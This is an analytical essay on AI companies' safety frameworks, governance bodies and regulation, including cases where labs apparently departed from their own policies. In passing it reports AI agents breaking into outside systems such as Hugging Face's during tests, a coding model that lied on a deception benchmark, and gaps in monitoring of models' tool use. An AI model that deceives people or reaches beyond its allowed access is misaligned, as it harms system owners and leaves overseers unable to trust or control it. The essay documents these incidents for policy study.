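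The deadline clearly affected the timing. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American startup, published frameworks in mid-2024. Then, in the first ten days of February 2025, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs and xAI released a draft. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, and it is very unlikely that these six companies all acted in the same ten days by coincidence.

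It is less clear that the promise made companies write frameworks they would not otherwise have written. All twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 had signed the commitments, though Magic and NVIDIA signed only after the summit. But three of the twelve had published theirs before the summit, and only nine of the other seventeen signatories published one afterwards. The remaining eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. Companies that already intended to write a framework may also have been more willing to sign.

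The pattern of adoption among the companies somewhat resembles that of the cities in the civil service study. The first three companies to adopt a framework were building the most capable models of the time, so they had the most obvious need for one. Need predicts later adoption less well. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and was not at the frontier, published a framework, while Mistral, which develops comparable general-purpose models, did not. But twelve adopters are far too few for the statistics that the civil service study used. Need was also growing throughout. A company with no dangerous models in 2023 could reasonably expect to have some by 2025, so a late framework is not necessarily ceremonial.

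### How the law took over the companies' form

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS points out that the Act defines these duties broadly and gives little detail on how to meet them. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, provides that detail. A company that signs the Code agrees to write a "Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers defined by what models can do, including at least one tier that describes abilities no current model has. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

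California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. It applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, which also requires outside evaluation.

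For companies under these laws, the pressure to have a framework is coercive, and it shows in what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each wrote a second framework for legal purposes. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025, two months after the Code named it as one of four risks that need special attention. The Code may have prompted this, but Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation for some time and might have added it anyway. The fines are modest. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it covers, so a company that takes the law seriously is probably also thinking about its reputation and later lawsuits.

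By the time legislators asked for safety frameworks, twelve companies had written one or were about to. CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Under all nine, developers should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce risks. CSIS concludes that in the United States the strictest bills have failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" have become law.

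California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author then wrote SB 53. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to that bill in July 2025, but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators removed the same requirement from the RAISE Act. Both bills ended up requiring largely what the leading companies already did, with some additions such as a duty to report incidents.

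CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution". The same few companies advised legislators in each jurisdiction, and many of the same experts and campaign groups took part. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another and co-wrote the policy report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. Some of the campaign groups had the same philanthropic funders. These overlaps are good evidence of a connected field, and they fit normative pressure better than the idea that Europe exported its rules.

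The agreement across the nine texts is less impressive than it sounds. Lawmakers from different states coordinated their bills, so the six bills are not independent. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal because Anthropic had written it to influence the same debates. The texts also differ considerably on which models and harms they cover. For example, the EU includes risks to fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out.

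There is quite direct evidence of copying among legislators, because their bills share arbitrary details. People solving the same problem independently may well agree on its main features, but are unlikely to agree on such details. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, and most of the state bills use the same number. No known danger begins at exactly that point, and the EU set its threshold ten times lower. Similarly, after California lowered the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts bills followed.

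The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how organizations come to shape the laws that govern them. When a law is vague, such as a ban on discrimination at work, employers respond with structures of their own design, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Their lawyers and personnel managers come to see these structures as signs of compliance, and eventually judges do too. In two 1998 decisions, the US Supreme Court accepted such procedures as part of a defence in certain harassment cases.

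Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over that period to infer from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred most often when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something about the organization that a court could not observe. Edelman and colleagues argue that this weakens the law, because an employer can have all the right procedures and still discriminate.

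The AI Act fits this account well. Its duties are broad, and the Code that specifies them draws on structures the companies already had. American legislators wrote the companies' form directly into statute, without waiting for judges to accept it. If Edelman and colleagues are right about when courts defer, deference is likely in AI safety, because nobody can directly observe whether a lab has reduced the risk of catastrophe. A regulator could easily settle for checking that a framework exists and has the right headings.

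The comparison has limits. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, so a framework can be evidence against a company that ignores it. Some supporters also wanted the law to adopt the companies' form from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general structure of these policies as "if-then commitments", argued that voluntary adoption could produce a prototype for regulation. Legislators who copy that prototype may be acting sensibly if it has been tested. Structures that employers design for themselves can also affect what they do. In an earlier study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite, Edelman found that equal employment laws changed employers' structures first and their practice later, even though employers had a large say in what compliance meant.

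### The case for a common answer

The labs face much the same risks because their models are built in similar ways, can help with similar crimes, and improve at a similar pace. Some similarity between their safety policies is therefore unsurprising. Testing a model before release and deciding in advance which results would be alarming are also fairly obvious precautions. Tolbert and Zucker argued that institutional theory adds little when organizations in similar circumstances have similar structures, because resource dependence already explains the similarity. They thought the theory was needed when organizations in very different circumstances have similar structures.

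Hiring from the same pool also does not establish why labs' safety frameworks are similar. Specialists who move between labs may bring professional habits with them, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, but they may also bring knowledge of what works. Similarly, a hospital that hires surgeons from other hospitals will end up with similar operating theatres, and that similarity can benefit patients.

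The frameworks contain evidence for both sides. Companies have adapted theirs to some extent. Cohere's and NVIDIA's, for example, cover discrimination, which makes sense for companies whose customers use AI for ordinary business. But an analysis by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarizes, found that the frameworks share a high-level structure and generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management. A company looking for the best solution, rather than following its peers, would probably start with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The labs can fairly reply that older methods of estimating risk rely on accident statistics, which hardly exist for AI, but this does not explain why so few frameworks provide for internal audit, which needs no such statistics.

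China offers a useful comparison because its developers work on the same technology in a different organizational field. None of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety framework of this type by December 2025, which suggests that the technical problem alone does not produce them. Seventeen companies had instead signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, promising to test models before release and throughout their use. Chinese regulation already required many AI services to undergo security assessments, which emphasized content, before public release. Chinese companies have adopted the forms that their own government and industry bodies asked for, as the theory predicts.

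The comparison is imperfect, however. Chinese models have mostly been some months behind the leading American ones, so their developers may have felt less need for safety frameworks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, also published a framework in July 2025 as a model for Chinese developers. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. People in a different organizational field arrived at much the same structure, either because the problem requires it or because they had read the American versions.

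On present evidence, the two accounts explain different things. The danger of the models and the shared thinking of a small group of specialists explain reasonably well why safety frameworks exist and consist of thresholds and safeguards. Institutional pressure better explains why so many companies published a framework when they did, and why large companies can no longer go without one.

More evidence could change this judgement. If need mainly shapes the frameworks, a lab would revise its own after its tests or accidents revealed something new, and the frameworks of labs with different products would diverge. If legitimacy matters more, labs would revise their frameworks soon after a prominent rival or a regulator made a change, and the frameworks would share arbitrary details and omissions as well as good ideas. Early drafts and correspondence with advisers would be more informative than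 the finished texts, but the labs have published little of either.

The revenue limit in SB 53 and the RAISE Act provides another way to test whether companies publish frameworks because the law requires it. A developer with revenue of $450 million may have models as dangerous as those of a developer with $550 million, but only the larger company has to publish a framework. The law is probably the main reason if companies wait to publish until the year they cross the limit, but it cannot be if those just below the limit publish as often as those just above it.

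## Boards, committees and safety teams with similar titles and different powers

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. All six companies agreed to set up the same safety bodies, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and SpaceX is best known for rockets.

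### One template for six companies

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

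Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. Anthropic, for example, had already committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. In 2023, seven AI companies made promises to the White House, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller pointed out then that those promises did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

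Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the new accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on it. Both companies do have published safety frameworks.

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is softer, because each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

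The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors' task is unsettled. In September they were to assess whether a company's controls work, but under the December statement they are to "monitor model safety", which could be a much bigger job or a looser description of the same one. Either wording would allow an auditor who reads the company's internal records or one who sees only what management sends. The timing is also awkward, because a board committee that meets in January may have an auditor who started a few weeks earlier and standards that the company has only just written.

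The same template will also produce very different bodies. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, while a trust elects some of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board also oversees a search engine and an advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he will be able to replace the directors on any independent committee there. All six companies could meet the January date with a committee of the same name, and an outsider would learn little from the name.

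### Whether a promise to a president is coercive

DiMaggio and Powell defined coercive pressure to include persuasion and invitations to collude as well as force, so a voluntary promise to a president can qualify. A president influences export licences and government contracts, and few companies that depend on either would lightly refuse to sign. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

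But the companies seem to have written much of the accord themselves. According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), which draws on Semafor and Politico reporting, Zuckerberg had the idea after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

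The companies had other reasons to sign the accord. Several had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and local opposition to data centres was growing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

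On balance, this is weak coercion, much like the Seoul commitments. The White House brought rivals together and later got them to agree to dates, but it mostly endorsed arrangements that the companies had proposed. The accord probably meets the legitimacy condition for decoupling, since the companies signed it at least partly to reassure others. Their practice can't be checked against it until 2027, because none of the deadlines has passed.

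Facebook, now Meta, has faced much stronger coercion. In 2019 it settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The settlement required it to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee of independent directors. According to the commission, an independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them. An outside assessor has to gather its own evidence and may not rely mainly on management's word. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully, citing weaknesses the assessor had found. Meta disputed this. The arrangement may not have worked as intended, but the assessor did produce evidence that a regulator could use.

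### Five questions about power

The Facebook settlement dealt with several matters that the accord leaves to the companies. Five questions help to separate a body's title from its power:

1. Who appoints its members?
2. What may they see?
3. What may they stop?
4. Who can overrule them?
5. Who can remove them?

Financial auditors are a useful comparison because people generally don't expect them to have more power than they do. In an American listed company, independent directors, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts, choose the auditor. The auditor can ask for records and refuse to approve the accounts, but cannot stop the company from making a bad investment.

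A safety body's influence depends on a combination of authority, access to information and resources. A committee with the power to stop a release will rarely use it if management decides what the committee sees, while safety staff may see a great deal but lack the authority to stop anything. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Members of OpenAI's former Superalignment team complained about a lack of resources when they left.

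The table answers the questions for the main bodies at five labs. Most of the terms date from 2023 to 2025, so companies may have changed them since. "Unclear" means the terms don't answer the question.

| Body and date of its terms | Who appoints | What it may see | What it may stop | Who can overrule it | Who can remove members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2025 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety processes and reports from management | A model release | Probably the Foundation's full board | Probably the Foundation's full board |
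| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate | Test results and planned safeguards | Nothing | Chief executive or a delegate | Presumably the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board, 2023 | The Trust and other stockholders | Company records | Any company decision | Nobody inside the company | Those who elected them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | Sitting trustees | Notice of major corporate changes | Nothing directly | A large supermajority of stockholders | Sitting trustees, when one-year terms end |
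| Google DeepMind's safety councils, 2025 | Unclear | Response plans for models near a threshold | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's senior reviewers, 2025 | Management | Risk assessments | A model release | Zuckerberg | Management |
| xAI, 2026 | No comparable body identified | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names but very different powers. The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff who give advice and whom the chief executive can remove at will. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its four leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the authority to delay a release.

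The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan, and it agreed with them that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. When the company's directors decide on safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Most of the other Foundation directors sat on both boards at the time of the change, so the committee was less separate from the business than its place in the Foundation suggests.

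Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company's decisions through its board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority. They choose their own successors, so neither Anthropic's executives nor its investors can fill the Trust with allies. The trustees cannot halt a release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or eventually replace the ones they elected. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also limits the Trust's independence from investors.

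The public record is thinner for the other labs. Google DeepMind has named an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council as bodies that may review its response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, but its 2026 framework still leaves open who can block a release. At Meta, senior managers review the risks and decide, so they have the power to stop a model but little independence from the people who want to release it. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, let alone a committee to oversee one. The accord should at least give xAI's parent company a team and a committee, which could be a considerable change only for that company.

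### What OpenAI's leadership may still approve

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues' *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to establish what one of these policies permits. It uses affordance theory, a theory of what an object makes possible for different users, to grade how strongly each clause of the framework pushes someone towards or away from an action. The grades are "demands", "refuses", "requests", "encourages", "discourages" and "allows", and only the first two leave no way round the clause. The study applies these grades to OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee.

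They found requests for safety measures but no demands. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and sets the work's budget and staffing. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without its participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it.

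Coggins and colleagues read these clauses as allowing the chief executive to skip an evaluation or release a model with High or Critical capabilities against the group's advice. The board's committee can ask for reports and review such decisions, and the board may reverse them but is not required to.

Leadership may also relax the safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the decision publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

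OpenAI's framework requires no additional safeguards for a model below the High threshold. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework now encourages the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. They note that OpenAI had already released its o1 model after rating it medium for biological and chemical risks. "Allows" would be fairer than "encourages", since removing a label gives a company little incentive to release a model.

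Coggins and colleagues also check the framework's coverage against a repository that sorts AI risks into 24 categories. They find that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them, including discrimination and misinformation. This is a weaker criticism, because the framework is meant for severe harms and OpenAI tests for many other problems separately. They acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and deception, among other things.

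Coggins and colleagues argue, in part, that the framework cannot demand an evaluation because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every company policy, so it does not distinguish strict policies from lax ones. They also wrongly state that Altman co-leads the board's committee. They relied on the May 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee that September.

Their central finding holds despite these objections. The people who want to release a model can overrule the group that assesses it, and only the board has authority over them. The October 2025 terms have since given the board's committee a clearer power to halt releases, and SB 53 now obliges large developers to follow their frameworks. But the law does not make a framework's optional steps mandatory. If a framework allows the chief executive to reject a recommendation, a chief executive who does so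 is still following it.

Leaders can also use their discretion to be cautious, as OpenAI's did when they paused some work on Astra. The study could not have predicted that pause because it examined what the framework permits, not what the leadership was likely to do.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had already used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its board chose its own members and answered to a mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no vote on the board, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Few bodies at any lab have looked stronger on paper by the five questions.

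On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

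Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. The board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed.

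Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, but its directors agreed to a settlement because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff, with Microsoft's help, could therefore overrule the board in practice, which is a clear example of resource dependence.

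Another reading is that the board simply handled the dismissal badly. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company. In 2025 testimony for a lawsuit, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. A board with a detailed public case, a successor whom staff trusted and Microsoft's support might well have succeeded in removing Altman.

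The mistakes clearly mattered, but the last item on that list largely supports the argument about dependence. A board that needs its largest investor's support to dismiss the chief executive does not have the independent power its charter describes. Boards and investors do sometimes force out powerful founders. Travis Kalanick, for example, resigned as head of Uber in 2017 after its major investors demanded it. At OpenAI, investors and employees supported the chief executive.

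The crisis is a poor example of decoupling because the directors had a formal power and used it, so there was no lasting gap between the rule and what they did. Their defeat was only partial, since Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation.

How much the episode reveals about safety decisions is also uncertain. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make safety part of the breakdown in trust. In either case, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

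The power to stop one release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because delaying a model for a month harms staff and investors much less and gives them less reason to revolt. In this respect, OpenAI's present committee may be more useful than the 2023 board, even though the board's power sounds greater. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, mainly has power over who sits on Anthropic's board, so the trustees would have to start a fight over control of the company to change a decision that the directors supported.

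That fight could become harder to win as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that its prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who read that warning before buying could hardly claim they weren't told why directors might hold back a model. But they could still sell their shares, and employees who own stock would lose money if the price fell.

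## Policies that labs did not follow

A rule that leaves the decision to the chief executive is hard to break. Labs have also made more specific promises about things like a share of computing power, a deadline or a maximum test score, and outsiders can compare these promises with what the labs did.

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organization adopts a policy and keeps it in place, but its staff never carry it out or routinely break it. In 2012, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished it from means-ends decoupling and also called it symbolic adoption.

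Four kinds of evidence help show that a company did not follow its policy. The first is the text of the promise as it stood at the time. The second is a record of conduct, such as a release date, a test score or a budget. The third is the company's response, which may reveal an exception or a fact that critics missed. Finally, there must be signs that the gap between policy and conduct lasted. Under the working test, decoupling also requires that the company adopted the policy partly for legitimacy, which is easy to show in the cases below. Three of them concern safety frameworks that the companies had promised governments they would publish and follow. The fourth concerns a public pledge that OpenAI made while recruiting researchers.

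### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Such a team needs its employer's computing power to test its methods on large models.

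Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors and that its budget had never come close to 20%.

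Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. Leike's account partly supports it, because he described a shortage but gave no figure. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. In these replies, neither Altman nor OpenAI said how much computing power the team had received.

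The pledge was also vague because it set no yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect equal amounts each year or most of the total in the last year. OpenAI could in theory have given the team very little for ten months and still kept its promise by mid-2027, but such a plan is hard to reconcile with refusing the team's requests and then dissolving the team.

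The dissolution alone is weak evidence, because other staff can take over a team's work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI divided its preparedness team's work among senior staff in July 2026, although OpenAI says the team still exists. The company still slowed its work on Astra a few weeks later. The refused requests are stronger evidence. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI withheld the resources for ten months while its pledge was still in effect, which meets the working test.

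### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

At the Seoul summit, xAI agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The draft it released that month was mostly placeholders, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a more complete version in August, six months after the deadline. The article presents the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that is a party to several of these disputes.

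Under the August version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had lied 71.9% of the time, according to xAI's own documentation for the model.

xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with such a model, because it acts on a computer as well as answering questions. There is a simpler objection. A company sets a number in advance so that it cannot decide, once it has a finished model, that this one is a special case. xAI made an exception within a week.

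xAI broke a promise when it missed the deadline, but it ended that gap by publishing. Its breach of the limit on lying is a stronger case. Birch, the hypothetical lab that released an untested model by mistake, withdrew it once a colleague noticed. xAI knew its model's score, released the model anyway and kept it on the market. This meets the working test for one product, but it does not show that xAI ignored the limit in general, because a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met the limit with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the article also says it is below the limit, so it must be a dishonesty rate.) The score is so close to the limit that xAI may have worked on the model until it passed.

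### The updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google DeepMind promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends more computing power on reasoning before it answers. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference comes from the extra computing power, but the increase is large enough that Google may have had to test again.

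The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that the model had passed them.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with its own model card (a document that describes a model and its tests). In the announcement, Google described the new model as the improved core behind Deep Think's recent results. That description contradicts the spokesperson's first answer and supports Gallagher's suspicion that people had been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of the previous one.

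In its framework, however, Google promised to evaluate the model. If it ran the additional evaluations before 12 February, it may have kept that promise while misleading the public about which model it had tested. If it ran them afterwards, the gap lasted about a week. Only Google's internal records could show which happened. Google may have a habit of disclosing late, since it published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card about three weeks after releasing an experimental version of that model in March 2025. But late disclosure does not establish that Google skipped the evaluations, so the public evidence does not meet the working test.

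### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerns one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column requires strong protections against misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend) if a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. Another column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), undermine the company's control of every other danger.

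OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), discloses that the company monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. In a note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

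The Midas Project used facts that OpenAI itself had supplied to argue that the company had broken its framework and therefore also SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI said that the substitute tests had found no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

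The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

The text favours the critics, though not decisively. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy, so OpenAI's reading adds a phrase from the explanation of the risk to the rule. A separate table in the framework already suggests a misalignment report for models with long-range autonomy that are High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement in the cybersecurity row would add little to that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, ten months before the disputed release, described cybersecurity as the only category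 that triggered safeguards of this kind. But it is reasonable to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses, and OpenAI did put autonomy in the same row.

The disputed rule also covers OpenAI's internal use of the model. Most of the argument has been about the public release, which the rule did not forbid. The working test remains undecided here because the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI departed from the policy.

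Internal safeguards became more important in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. This makes OpenAI's narrow reading of the rule look less prudent, though it does not prove the February allegation.

The dispute has had no known legal outcome. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state has since opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That investigation concerns a later event and may never settle the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

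A newer allegation by the Midas Project would be better evidence of a lasting gap. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assign it a risk tier in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tier for any of them.

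OpenAI published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments their legal framework calls for. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the law. It may have assigned the tiers privately. If it did not, it departed from the same written policy at three releases in a row.

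### Releases that a framework changed

OpenAI's framework also changed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity. But the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks, so OpenAI could not rule out that level and applied the safeguards for it as a precaution.

Users had to log in to use the model's advanced cybersecurity functions, and those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. An automated monitor checked requests and answers, and OpenAI could send risky traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI called this its most comprehensive set of cybersecurity safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous, but in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good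 At Coding* he praised the company for the precautionary rating.

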